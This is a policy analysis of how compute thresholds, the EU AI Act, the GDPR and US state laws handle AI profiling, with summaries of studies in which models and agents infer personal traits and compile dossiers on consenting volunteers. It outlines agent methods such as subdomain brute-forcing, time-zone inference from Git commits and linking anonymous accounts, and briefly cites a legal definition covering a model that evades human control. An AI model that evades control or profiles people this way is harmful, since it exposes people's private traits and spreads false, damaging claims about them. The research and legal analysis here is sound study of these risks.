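One criticism of compute thresholds is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 a little over two years later.

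Governments can update a compute threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on what the law is meant to cover. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise as developers spend more, while one meant to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon should fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary, and mentions improvements in algorithms as a reason. Its test is relative to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged the concern about less advanced models in SB 53, finding that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

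Distillation creates a similar problem. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one to transfer some of its abilities at much lower cost. New York's bill expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model when it was introduced in 2025, but the current text omits that clause. In Europe, the developer of the small model must count the computation used to generate private training data with the large model, but can leave out the computation used to train the large model. The guidelines are less clear when both models belong to the same company. They treat a provider's later development of a model, apparently including distillation, as part of that model's lifecycle, which suggests that the small model could have the same regulatory status as the large one.

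Finally, a training compute threshold does not count an agent's tools or the computation spent on each answer, for example on trying several solutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that abilities increasingly depend on both. The Commission can consider tools when it designates a model, but only case by case. The best defence of the thresholds is that they can serve as a first filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended, to identify the models that deserve closer evaluation. An imperfect measure is acceptable for that purpose if someone then examines what the models can do.

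### Why the thresholds miss profiling

A filter of this kind is useful only if most of the models that pass through it are harmless, and with profiling they are not. A pregnancy score with 25 weights, one for each product, might be trained by going through the records of a million customers 100 times. By the same formula, that takes about 1.5 × 10^10 operations, less than a trillionth of the lower European threshold. The weather model in the Commission's examples uses 10^24 operations and profiles nobody. Any threshold low enough to include the pregnancy score would also include the weather model, so changing the number would not help.

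Even a very large profiling model could fall outside these laws. If a company used 10^26 operations to train a model that only predicted people's health from their purchases, the model would not be general-purpose in Europe, for the same reason that the chess model is not. The American laws probably would not cover it either, since they apply only to models designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

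A company that adapts a general-purpose model for profiling is also unlikely to take on the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Fine-tuning the largest Llama 3.1 model on a billion tokens of customer records to predict who is ill would take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the computation used in the original training. The GDPR would still apply to the records and the predictions, but the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models would impose no duties on the company.

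Models that cross the thresholds can also profile people, but the resulting duties mostly concern other dangers. In California and New York, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades human control. A frontier model could infer the sexual orientation of everyone in California without creating a catastrophic risk under this definition.

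The European definition is broader because systemic risks include serious effects on fundamental rights, including privacy. A provider might have to consider whether its model makes mass profiling easier. However, the Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider could object that companies have predicted health and creditworthiness with simple software for decades. The Commission could answer that only advanced models can draw such conclusions from any text or photograph at negligible cost. That answer is plausible, but under it the Act would cover new forms of profiling and leave the old ones to other laws.

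The ordinary duties for general-purpose models may be more useful. Providers must describe a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. An employer's software supplier could use this information to judge whether the model might draw conclusions about applicants' health. But the documentation the Commission describes does not specifically include tests of which traits the model can infer.

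### Regulating models that are "capable of" inferring traits

If a legislature tried to solve these problems by replacing the compute threshold with a test of whether a model can infer sensitive traits, the law would address the relevant ability but cover almost every language model. When someone writes that they cannot eat before sunset this month, a model needs to connect the remark with Ramadan to reply sensibly. A model that can explain what prenatal vitamins are for can also guess why a customer bought them. The law would apply to small models on phones as well as the largest ones, whether or not anyone used them to evaluate people.

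Developers could not easily avoid such a rule by removing a model's ability to infer personal facts, because that ability is part of understanding what people write. An AI medical assistant that failed to connect a missed period with pregnancy would be dangerous. The rule's duties would therefore have to be light enough to apply to every language model, which might make them too light for a system that screens job applicants.

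A trigger limited to models that infer traits accurately would be hard for the legislature to define, because accuracy depends on the people being assessed as well as the model. For example, a model might recognise 90% of pregnant customers and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If 2% of a shop's customers are pregnant, only about 16% of those it flags are pregnant. If the shop uses it only on visitors to its baby department, half of whom are pregnant, 90% of those it flags are pregnant. A regulator would have to choose a population, a set of data and a way of questioning the model before it could say whether the model was covered, and a deployer could change all three. The Commission met a similar difficulty when it decided what counts as general-purpose. It concluded that listing the required capabilities was not feasible and used computation instead.

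Another option is to cover only models that infer traits much better than older methods do. This would exclude most weak models, but also Target's score, an older method that was evidently good enough for the company to use.

Capability triggers work better for abilities that few models have and that could cause great harm if misused even once, such as expert help with a biological weapon. The government then needs to find a few developers before they release their models, and compute is a reasonable way to find them. The ability to profile people is already widespread, and the harm depends on who infers what about whom. Compute could still help decide how much a company must do once another trigger applies. It would be reasonable to require a developer that used 10^26 operations to train a model to test which traits the model infers, and to ask much less of a shop with a score based on 25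 products.

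## What can current models and agents infer about people?

*Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and three colleagues at ETH Zurich, was an early study of how well language models infer personal traits. The researchers gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, income, occupation and location. Human readers, who could use a search engine, had labelled the same users. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched these labels with its first guess about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human work. In the paper's best-known example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne, and the model infers that the writer lives there. Later researchers have studied agents that collect the evidence themselves.

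### Finding, deducing and guessing

In these experiments, "infer" covers three activities that a law might treat differently. A system finds a fact if someone has already recorded it. It deduces a fact if nobody has recorded it but evidence about that person supports it. It guesses from a stereotype if it applies a belief about a group to one of its members. Target found some pregnancies in its baby-shower registry and deduced others from purchases. It would have been guessing from a stereotype if it had assumed that every newly married 28-year-old woman was pregnant.

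When a model finds a fact about someone, the source can be corrected or taken down. This doesn't work in the same way for a fact the model deduces, because that fact may follow from several records that are harmless on their own. When a model guesses from a stereotype, it is wrong about people who differ from their group, so its errors are not spread evenly.

Deducing and guessing differ in degree, since both rest on probability. Suppose a chatbot has as many female users as male, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women ask it about programming. The probability that someone who asks about programming is a man is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%, so a system that always answers "man" is wrong about 40% of the people who ask. Waiting for a hook turn is much stronger evidence, in this case that someone lives in Melbourne, because few people elsewhere ever do it. A stereotype may also be false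 of the group, and if women ask about programming as often as men do, the question is not evidence of gender.

*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives an example of deducing something that no single source contains. Someone posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a computer-security conference, with the personal details masked, and mentions that it is their first paper. Another of their posts praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the region it was posted from. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers that shows the order of the authors and their universities. If only one paper on the list has a first author from a university in that region, an agent can work out who wrote the posts. Privacy researchers call this the mosaic effect.

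### Posts, usernames and adverts

Pseudonymous accounts offer little protection against a system that reads everything a person has posted. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system of four agents. One agent plans the work, another downloads a user's posts in batches of ten, a third extracts personal details and a fourth removes duplicates and contradictions. The researchers ran it on 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced an average of 86 personal details per user, including some about health and relationships. It was more than 120 times faster than human profilers, at a fiftieth of the cost.

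Two of the authors checked 1,000 of these details and counted one as correct only if both agreed. AutoProfiler rates its own confidence from 1 to 5, and every detail rated 4 or 5, about 98% of the total, passed the check. But the authors could judge only whether the posts supported a detail, because they could not ask the users whether it was true. A man who lies on Reddit about his job would count as correctly profiled. The score also combines details that users state outright with details that the system had to deduce, such as a man's height from his worry about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car. On 300 invented profiles with known traits, AutoProfiler did significantly better than the method of Staab and his colleagues.

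In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could infer a user's demographics when given only a username. They set up 48 accounts on X, one for each combination of four age groups, two genders, two political leanings and three levels of socioeconomic status. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each account. X suspended 21 of the accounts, mostly after they became public. For the remaining 27, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and a browsing version of Llama 3 always tried to look up the account and never refused. The researchers then tested the two OpenAI models on 1,384 real users who had reported their own traits in a 2018 survey. They describe the overall accuracy as moderate to high.

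Two features of the design make this result hard to interpret. The "adult" age group ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so a model could do well on age by answering "adult" every time. GPT-4o also wrote the artificial accounts' posts to fit an assigned type of person, so a model could score well on those accounts by recognising GPT-4o's stereotypes.

The artificial accounts were more useful for showing what the models relied on. When the researchers removed parts of each profile, they found that the models used names and profile pictures to infer gender and political orientation, which biased the results. Most of this bias disappeared among the survey participants, whose accounts were more active. This suggests that a model relies on stereotypes when it has little evidence about someone. A model from the French company Mistral gave mostly wrong answers, and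 when the researchers asked it to explain one, it replied that it could not access individual accounts. It had still answered the original question, so a confident answer does not prove that a model has accessed the account.

People choose what they post but have little control over which adverts they see. Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by politics, religion, health or sexual orientation in 2022, but its software still shows adverts to the people most likely to respond, and those people often share such traits. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could infer a person's traits from the adverts they see. The study used over 435,000 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers, whose browsers saved them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert, then predicted six traits, including education, employment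 and preferred political party, from each browsing session. Finally, it combined its notes on all of a person's sessions into one profile.

Chen and colleagues found that the model consistently did better than predictions based only on how common each trait is in census figures, so the adverts must contain information about the individual. It also matched or beat human annotators at 1/223 of their cost, though this is a weaker test because few people have any practice at working out from adverts how a stranger votes. A single browsing session was enough for a useful profile. A browser extension that finds coupons could collect the same adverts, since it already has permission to read the pages a user visits.

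Most of the model's inferences from adverts fall between deduction and stereotype. An advert for a retirement village is evidence of the viewer's age partly because Facebook's software selected it using much more data about the viewer. An advert for power tools may lead a model to answer "man" only because it associates tools with men, and the accuracy figures do not separate this kind of inference from the first.

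Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 465 people installed an app called Priva-See. The app sent data from their photos, calendars and contacts to a language model, with instructions to guess their sensitive traits and explain each guess. The researchers report that the model could often draw accurate and invasive conclusions, though it was sometimes wrong. Some of these conclusions were about the participants' friends and relatives, who may not have installed the app.

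### Chat logs without the stated facts

Companies and researchers often anonymise text by deleting names, places and statements people make about themselves. This removes stated facts but leaves evidence from which a system can deduce or guess them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, measured how much of this evidence remains. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who reported their age group, gender and country. They then removed messages in which users stated traits such as age, gender, religion or ethnicity, and had Meta's Llama 3.3 infer each user's age group, gender and country from the rest.

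They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the people in a category and is usually right when it assigns someone to it. A perfect score is 1. The scores below are averages weighted by the size of each category:

| Trait | Weighted F1 | Whom the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | About a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis |
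| Gender | 0.76 | Half of the women |
| Age group | 0.51 | Everyone aged 45 or over |

All three scores were well above those of simpler methods, such as always choosing the most common category. The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the information about gender and country, so deleting old conversations would do little to prevent these inferences.

Averages like these can hide very poor results for a minority. Of the 212 Indian participants who gave the researchers additional data, 174 were men. A program that labelled everyone in that group a man would be right 82% of the time without recognising any women. In the full sample, Llama recognised only about half of the women.

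Zaman and Garimella also studied 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes behind many of its answers. The model treated technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. It could therefore label a Pakistani woman who wrote fluent English and asked about software as an American man. Some of its correct answers about country probably rested on better evidence. For example, anyone could deduce the country of a person who writes to ChatGPT in Portuguese and asks about Brazilian taxes, even though she has not stated it.

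For the 212 Indian participants, the researchers also compared ChatGPT histories with Google searches and YouTube records. Searches were better evidence of religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations were better evidence of age, education and voting preference. The researchers also asked participants about caste but did not let the model infer it, because they worried that such inferences could legitimise automated profiling by caste.

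Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. It is less certain that the remaining mistakes would be spread more evenly across groups, because newer models also learn from text that represents some much better than others.

### An agent compared with private investigators

Agents can go further by identifying an anonymous person and then collecting what else is known about them. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* describes an experiment on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. A language model summarised the details left in each transcript, such as the scientist's field and education, and an agent searched the web for a match. The agent correctly identified at least 9 of the 33 people the researchers analysed.

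*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. The agent starts with a person's name and enough detail to distinguish them from others with the same name. It then searches for information, forms hypotheses, checks them against other sources and writes a dossier, with almost no human help. It used social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search leaked data, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026). It had no access to closed government or company systems. The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 people, all of whom had consented. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100.

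To compare the agent with professional investigators, the researchers hired three at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as their families, relationships and homes. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI, and spent about four hours per investigation.

| | Average cost | Questions answered correctly |
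|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators | $284 | 55% |
| Agent with a small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

At equal accuracy, the agent was about 18 times cheaper. It also answered 15 questions that no investigator managed to answer.

The sample was only seven people, and the investigators, unusually, could not interview witnesses, visit places or use certain offline sources. Antipov notes that the researchers acknowledge these limits. The result is good evidence that agents can investigate someone online much more cheaply than human investigators, but it doesn't show that they could replace an investigator who can interview people in person.

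The volunteers' own assessments cover more people. Of the roughly 140, 89 read their whole dossier and completed a questionnaire, rating its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. This is a better check than AutoProfiler's, because the volunteers knew the truth about their own lives. However, people who finish a long dossier about themselves may differ from those who do not. About 80% thought at least one fact in their dossier would have been extremely hard to discover. The median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings.

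The volunteers also estimated how long a person would need to compile a similar dossier. Their median answer was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. These opinions are weaker evidence than the timed comparison, since the volunteers may never have hired an investigator. If the median is roughly right, a dossier would cost about $2,160 at the investigators' hourly rate. Dossiers on a company's 1,000 employees would then cost over $2 million from investigators and about $100,000 from the agent. Most people have never been worth a $2,000 investigation to anyone, which has protected their privacy even when the information about them was public.

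### What the agent did beyond web search

Some of the agent's methods were more like those of a hacker or a detective than those of a search engine. Paleka and colleagues mention "brute-forcing subdomains", or trying many possible web addresses under a domain, such as "photos" or "old" followed by the site's name, until one works. A page found this way may be public, in that anyone can open it, even though no other page links to it. Its owner may have assumed that nobody would ever see it.

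The agent also inferred time zones from commits in Git, a program that software developers use to keep a history of their changes. Each commit, or saved change, normally includes the time and the computer's local time zone, so several years of commits may show when a programmer moved abroad or travelled. The programmer probably never thought of the published code as a record of where they were.

Subdomain searches mainly find existing information, and the commits are an example of deduction. The most sensitive results often combined the two. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr, in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), describes a volunteer whose dossier revealed an affair he thought he had hidden well. The agent had worked out the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped. Even the person concerned may be unable to tell whether an agent found a fact or deduced it. Another volunteer was sure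 he had never published the home address in his dossier and believed the agent had deduced it, but he could not easily have known whether a commercial database contained it.

Other dossiers linked volunteers to anonymous accounts they had used for a long time. One mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution, and another mentioned a father who had disappeared years before. Relatives often put facts like these online, so a person cannot keep them private just by being careful.

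The researchers also tried to mislead the agent about one volunteer by planting false information online, including a different birth year and home town, altered internship dates, and thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent compared its sources and wrote in the dossier that the person appeared to be deliberately obscuring some details. According to ifanr, only the mention of the girlfriend had any effect, making the agent use 5% more of its budget on checking. This was a single case with mild, reversible decoys, so a more determined effort might work better.

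### Wrong inferences and their victims

Almost all the volunteers (97%) found at least one mistake in their dossier. The dossiers were so long that they could contain mistakes and still get a high average rating. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could be neither confirmed nor refuted. At that rate, a dossier with 500 statements would contain about 15 false ones.

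Some of the errors were harmless. In one dossier, the agent took a Facebook page for a family's cat to be the profile of the volunteer's sister. But the agent also wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Ifanr reports that 13% of the false statements the researchers assessed could have caused significant harm. At that rate, the hypothetical dossier with 15 errors would contain about two errors that could cause significant harm, and the hundreds of accurate statements around them would make them easier to believe.

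Mistaking a cat for a sister is a failed deduction, which an employer could discover by checking the page. Llama's mistakes about women and Pakistanis, by contrast, came from stereotypes about millions of people, so any company that used the same model would tend to misjudge the same users. A female programmer might miss adverts for women's scholarships on one service after another. She would have no single false record to correct and might never learn why she wasn't shown them.

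A false inference can be as harmful as a true one when somebody acts on it. If an employer avoids hiring pregnant women, an applicant whom its software wrongly marks as pregnant loses the job just as a pregnant applicant would. Someone whom a model wrongly labels as gay may face the same violence or blackmail as someone it labels correctly. A more accurate model would mislabel fewer people, but it would also expose more of those who had kept the trait private. Among Paleka and colleagues' volunteers, 27% thought that their dossier, which was mostly accurate, could seriously harm them or people close to them. Of the volunteers, 42% said that AI assistants should usually refuse to do this kind of profiling, and 14% said that they should usually help.

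## Which triggers still work for general-purpose models and agents?

Lawmakers wrote most existing triggers for products with a single job. Today an employer can assess applicants with a product built for that purpose, with a general-purpose model or with an agent, and a trigger that covers one of these may miss another. Suppose a building firm needs a bookkeeper and is considering three tools:

- A classifier reads applicants' typed answers to a few questions and scores their conscientiousness, meaning how careful and reliable they are. Its vendor trained it on the answers of several thousand employees who had also taken a personality test.
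- A general-purpose assistant receives 200 CVs from the manager, who asks it for the ten best applicants.
- An agent receives the instruction to fill the post. It can search the web, and it keeps notes from earlier work for the firm. It writes the advert, looks for suitable people who have not applied, reads what it can find about them and proposes three for interview.

### Technique, sensor and compute

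A technique-based trigger covers the classifier, the assistant and the agent, because all three use machine-learned models and so meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system. (If the classifier were a logistic regression, the vendor could argue that the Commission's guidelines exclude it.) But the firm's spam filter also meets the definition, so the trigger doesn't single out the tools that judge applicants.

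The agent also complicates the Act's exclusion of hand-written rules. To sort a large pile of applications, it might write a short program that awards points for a bookkeeping certificate and for each year of experience. If a recruiter had written the same program, it would probably not be AI, because Recital 12 excludes systems that run on rules defined only by people. But here a model defined the rules. If the firm reused the program the following year without the agent, the program's legal status could depend on whether a person or a model had written it.

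Whether a sensor-based trigger applies depends on the tool's input. The classifier analyses typed answers, which are not biometric data. If the vendor had trained it on recorded interviews, it would fall under an Illinois law that requires employers to get applicants' consent before AI analyses their videos. The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation would probably still not apply, because conscientiousness is neither an emotion nor a sensitive trait.

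The assistant also mostly reads text, but in some countries applicants attach a photograph to their CV. If the assistant deduced an applicant's race from her photograph, it might fall under the Act's ban on such systems, and the manager might never know that it had made the deduction. Nobody can know in advance what kind of data the agent will analyse. It may read only a candidate's professional profile, or it may find and analyse a video of her speaking at a conference. Sensor-based rules rely on a designer having fixed the input, but an agent chooses much of its input itself.

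Compute thresholds separate the classifier from the assistant and the agent, but not in a useful way. The classifier falls far below all of them, while the models behind the assistant and the agent probably exceed at least the lower European threshold. The resulting duties fall on the model's developer and are the same whether customers use the model to rank applicants or to write poems.

### The intended purpose of a system sold for everything

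Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so a use-based trigger works for the classifier in this case. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission gives a very similar product, which scores applicants' answers to determine whom the employer invites to interview, as an example of a high-risk system. The vendor could not avoid high-risk status by leaving the final decision to a recruiter, because under the draft, human involvement does not change what a system is for.

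The assistant is harder to classify because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which depends on what the provider says the system is for. The provider has to assess this before putting the system on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses the provider did not intend but could have expected. These ideas come from product-safety law and work well for a crane or a pacemaker, whose manufacturer knows what customers will do with it.

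A provider that sells an assistant for every kind of task has no particular purpose in mind. On a narrow reading of the definition, it could stay outside the high-risk rules by never mentioning recruitment, even though a manager could use the assistant for recruitment by typing one sentence.

Paragraph 12 of the general principles in the European Commission's draft covers systems that providers present as broadly applicable. If the provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat them as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough by itself, because the provider must describe any limits clearly and coherently in all its materials.

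Suppose the assistant's provider advertises it as a colleague for every department, and its website shows a personnel manager sorting job applications. Under paragraph 12, the assistant would be high-risk from the day it went on sale. A competitor could sell a nearly identical assistant that was not high-risk if its contracts, manuals and advertisements all ruled out use in recruitment.

The building firm's obligations depend on which of these it buys. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. If the firm ranked applicants with the competitor's assistant, it would have to manage the system's risks and document how it works, although it knows almost nothing about how the developer trained the model. The original provider normally has to help by handing over information, but it is excused if it clearly specified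 that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, the same exclusion that keeps it outside the high-risk rules.

If the firm bought the first assistant, Article 25 would not shift the responsibility in this way, because the system was already high-risk. Its provider would keep the main duties, and the firm would have the lighter duties of a deployer, such as following the instructions and overseeing the results. For the assistant, paragraph 12 therefore mainly affects who is responsible, since ranking the applicants is a high-risk use in either case.

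### Objections to paragraph 12

The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports that business groups feared the guidelines would classify general-purpose AI as high-risk. BSA, a trade association for companies that sell software to businesses, makes this complaint most fully in its response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It argues that paragraph 12 and two others would together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems.

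BSA wants the Commission to accept a provider's contractual limits on use when classifying a system. It argues that a customer who chooses a high-risk use should always be responsible for it, because providers often cannot see or control what customers do with a general-purpose tool. It adds that providers must classify a system when they put it on the market, before anyone has given a general-purpose system a high-risk use.

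A commentator writing as abeldantas replies in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that the industry has misdescribed paragraph 12 as making a system high-risk merely because it is capable of a high-risk task. He also thinks the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not exempt a model that customers can use for high-risk tasks.

The text supports him on the first point, because paragraph 12 applies only if the provider also presents the system broadly and fails to exclude high-risk uses. But BSA may still be right about the effect, since providers market general-purpose assistants as suitable for a broad range of tasks. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), many providers mention personnel work and recruitment in their marketing. The law firm reads paragraph 12 as a presumption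 that such systems are high-risk, which a provider can rebut only by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its documents, and it thinks this may be hard to do.

DLA Piper also says that the user of a general-purpose tool defines its intended purpose. That is close to what BSA wants, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act, whose definition refers to the use intended by the provider. The same definition is a problem for the Commission, because it refers to uses the provider has specified, whereas in paragraph 12 the Commission draws conclusions from what the provider has left out. The paragraph also relies on what is "reasonably foreseeable", the Act's own phrase for misuse outside the intended purpose. The Court of Justice could find that the Commission has stretched the text.

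Paragraph 12 could also cover too much. If a charity bought the broadly advertised assistant only to write its newsletter, a literal reading of the draft would make the charity the deployer of a high-risk system, because the draft classifies systems rather than tasks.

BSA's most practical request is for examples of contractual limits that would be sufficient. The general principles contain none, so a provider that wants to comply has to guess. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, also asked for clearer interpretations and warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application.

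Paragraph 12 has the advantage that an inspector can check it by reading brochures and contracts, but those documents do not show what the system does. A provider could exclude recruitment in all of them and still sell an assistant that ranks any CVs it receives.

Colorado's new law avoids much of this difficulty because it depends on how a company uses a system's output. If the output has more than a trivial influence on whom the building firm hires, the law applies, whichever of the three tools produced it and however the provider described it. California's rules also depend on actual use, but the firm would fall outside the duties on automated decisions if an attentive manager made the final choice. The disadvantage of relying on actual use is that a regulator has to start with the customers, which would mean finding thousands of small employers, most of whom cannot change the model. The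 European approach can reach the provider before the product goes on sale.

It is also uncertain which existing products the European rules will cover. The European Commission says in its draft that the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly after that date. BSA argues that the cut-off must move to 2 December 2027, when the rules on Annex III now take effect. Neither date would exempt an assistant for long if replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change, because providers often replace models.

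### When several components count as one system

Under paragraph 75 of the draft's chapter on Annex III, the European Commission treats separate programs as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about someone. A vendor might try to avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a recruitment tool into one program that converts CVs into a standard format, another that extracts each applicant's qualifications, and a third that compares them with the job description. The first two look like narrow procedural tasks, which Article 6(3) can exempt, but exemptions for individual programs no longer apply when the programs count as a single system.

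Paragraph 75 extends this to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided that the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The building firm's agent, for example, does in one afternoon what the draft describes as several products. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include searching social media for candidates and running a background check that produces a risk score. Writing a job description can be exempt if a recruiter has already listed the tasks and qualifications, but not if the software chooses the qualifications itself, as an agent told only to fill a post would have to do.

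The draft is less clear about how far the rule goes. Paragraph 90 repeats the rule without the condition that the actions serve a high-risk purpose, and denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read alone, it could deny the exemption to a tool that finds duplicate applications just because an agent calls it. The paragraph also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, apparently instead of paragraph 75. These look like drafting errors, but providers need them corrected in the final version.

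BSA objects that the rule would treat the developer of one component as if it had developed the whole high-risk system. Paragraph 75 does not identify the provider of a combined system. If the building firm connected one company's agent to another company's CV reader, either company could reasonably blame the other or the firm. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the Act divides responsibility among the companies involved in such a system.

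Some components remain outside the combined system. Under paragraph 76, a function stays exempt if it is separable and does not feed results into the assessment of an individual case. A calendar tool that an agent uses only to book interview rooms would meet this test. Web search is harder to classify because the search company offers it independently and for every purpose, but the results about a candidate may decide whether she gets an interview.

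Stored memory makes the boundary harder to find, because it connects tasks that nobody planned to connect. Suppose a manager asks the agent in January to organise a team lunch, and it notes that one employee does not eat pork. In May the manager asks the same agent which employees to promote, and the software supplies the January note along with everything else stored about the employees. Organising a lunch is not a high-risk use, but deciding on promotions is. If the note influenced the recommendation, both tasks would belong to one system under the Commission's reasoning. An inspector could determine this only by tracing which notes the agent had used.

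The combined-system rule also burdens employers whose agents search widely. BSA warns that a business using a sourcing tool on a recruitment platform might have to inform everyone on the platform, including people the tool passed over for a job they had never applied for. However, those passed over are also the least likely to discover that the tool assessed them.

### Profiling in the hiring case

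All three tools profile the applicants. Profiling requires the aim of evaluating someone, and the building firm has that aim whichever tool it chooses, because it wants to know who would be a good bookkeeper. The provider's advertising does not change this, since the GDPR places the main responsibility on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, which here is the firm. The GDPR duties already apply. From December 2027, profiling will also prevent a provider from claiming an exemption under Article 6(3) of the AI Act on the ground that its recruitment tool only prepares files for a human.

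The classifier most clearly meets the definition, because its only output is an evaluation. The assistant's objective comes from the manager's request. If the manager had asked it only to correct the spelling in the CVs, the same model would have processed the same data without profiling anyone.

The agent profiles the candidates too, but it also gathers information about people whom the firm never meant to evaluate. While reading a candidate's posts, it might find that her husband is seriously ill and infer that she will need time off. The firm is then using his illness to evaluate her, but it is doubtful that the firm is profiling him, because it has no interest in him. The information about his illness is still health data under the Court of Justice's broad reading of Article 9, whatever the firm's objective.

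| Trigger | Classifier | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique (machine learning) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor (biometric data) | No, because it reads text | No, unless it analyses photographs | Unknown until it has chosen its sources |
| Compute | No | Probably, but the duties ignore hiring | Probably, but the duties ignore hiring |
| Use intended by the provider (AI Act) | Yes | Depends on the marketing; if not, the employer becomes the provider | Depends on the marketing; if not, the employer becomes the provider |
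| Actual use (Colorado) | Yes, if the score influences the decision | Yes, if the ranking influences the decision | Yes, if the proposal influences the decision |
| Profiling (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Yes for candidates, doubtful for their relatives |

### Assistants that form a view of their users

Profiling is easy to identify in hiring, where the employer sets out to judge people, but harder to identify when a chatbot infers things about its user while answering a question. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a letter from her bank. To choose the right level of detail, the model may infer from her message that she knows little about mortgages and that English is not her first language. The provider would say that its objective was to explain the letter. A regulator could answer that assessing her knowledge in order to adapt the explanation is an evaluation, however brief.

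The Commission's draft does not resolve the question, because its answer depends on the purpose of a classification, and one reply can have several purposes. If the regulator's view prevailed, almost every conversation with a chatbot would involve profiling. That might be tolerable under the GDPR, since profiling is not illegal in itself, but the term would no longer distinguish explaining a letter from calculating a credit score.

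Memory makes it harder for a provider to say that it has no interest in the user. A chatbot with memory stores notes from earlier conversations, or searches the conversations themselves, and later adds relevant parts to the model's input. Users often disclose personal information in conversations with chatbots. Zaman and Garimella found it in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages that people donated to their study, and half of the users had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.

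If a user tells a chatbot that she is vegetarian and it saves a note of this, the note is only a record. If the chatbot later uses the note, along with remarks about her budget and children, to guess which restaurant she would like, it is predicting a personal preference, which is one of the aspects listed in the GDPR's definition of profiling. The provider could hardly call the prediction accidental, because it built the memory feature to adapt answers to each user.

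Advertising gives the provider a further objective. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced on 18 August that adverts would appear in 31 European countries from the following week, six months after tests began in the United States. Only users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* lists the current discussion, past chats, memory and a user's reactions to earlier adverts among the factors that can affect which adverts appear. The company says advertisers never see conversations and receive only total views and clicks.

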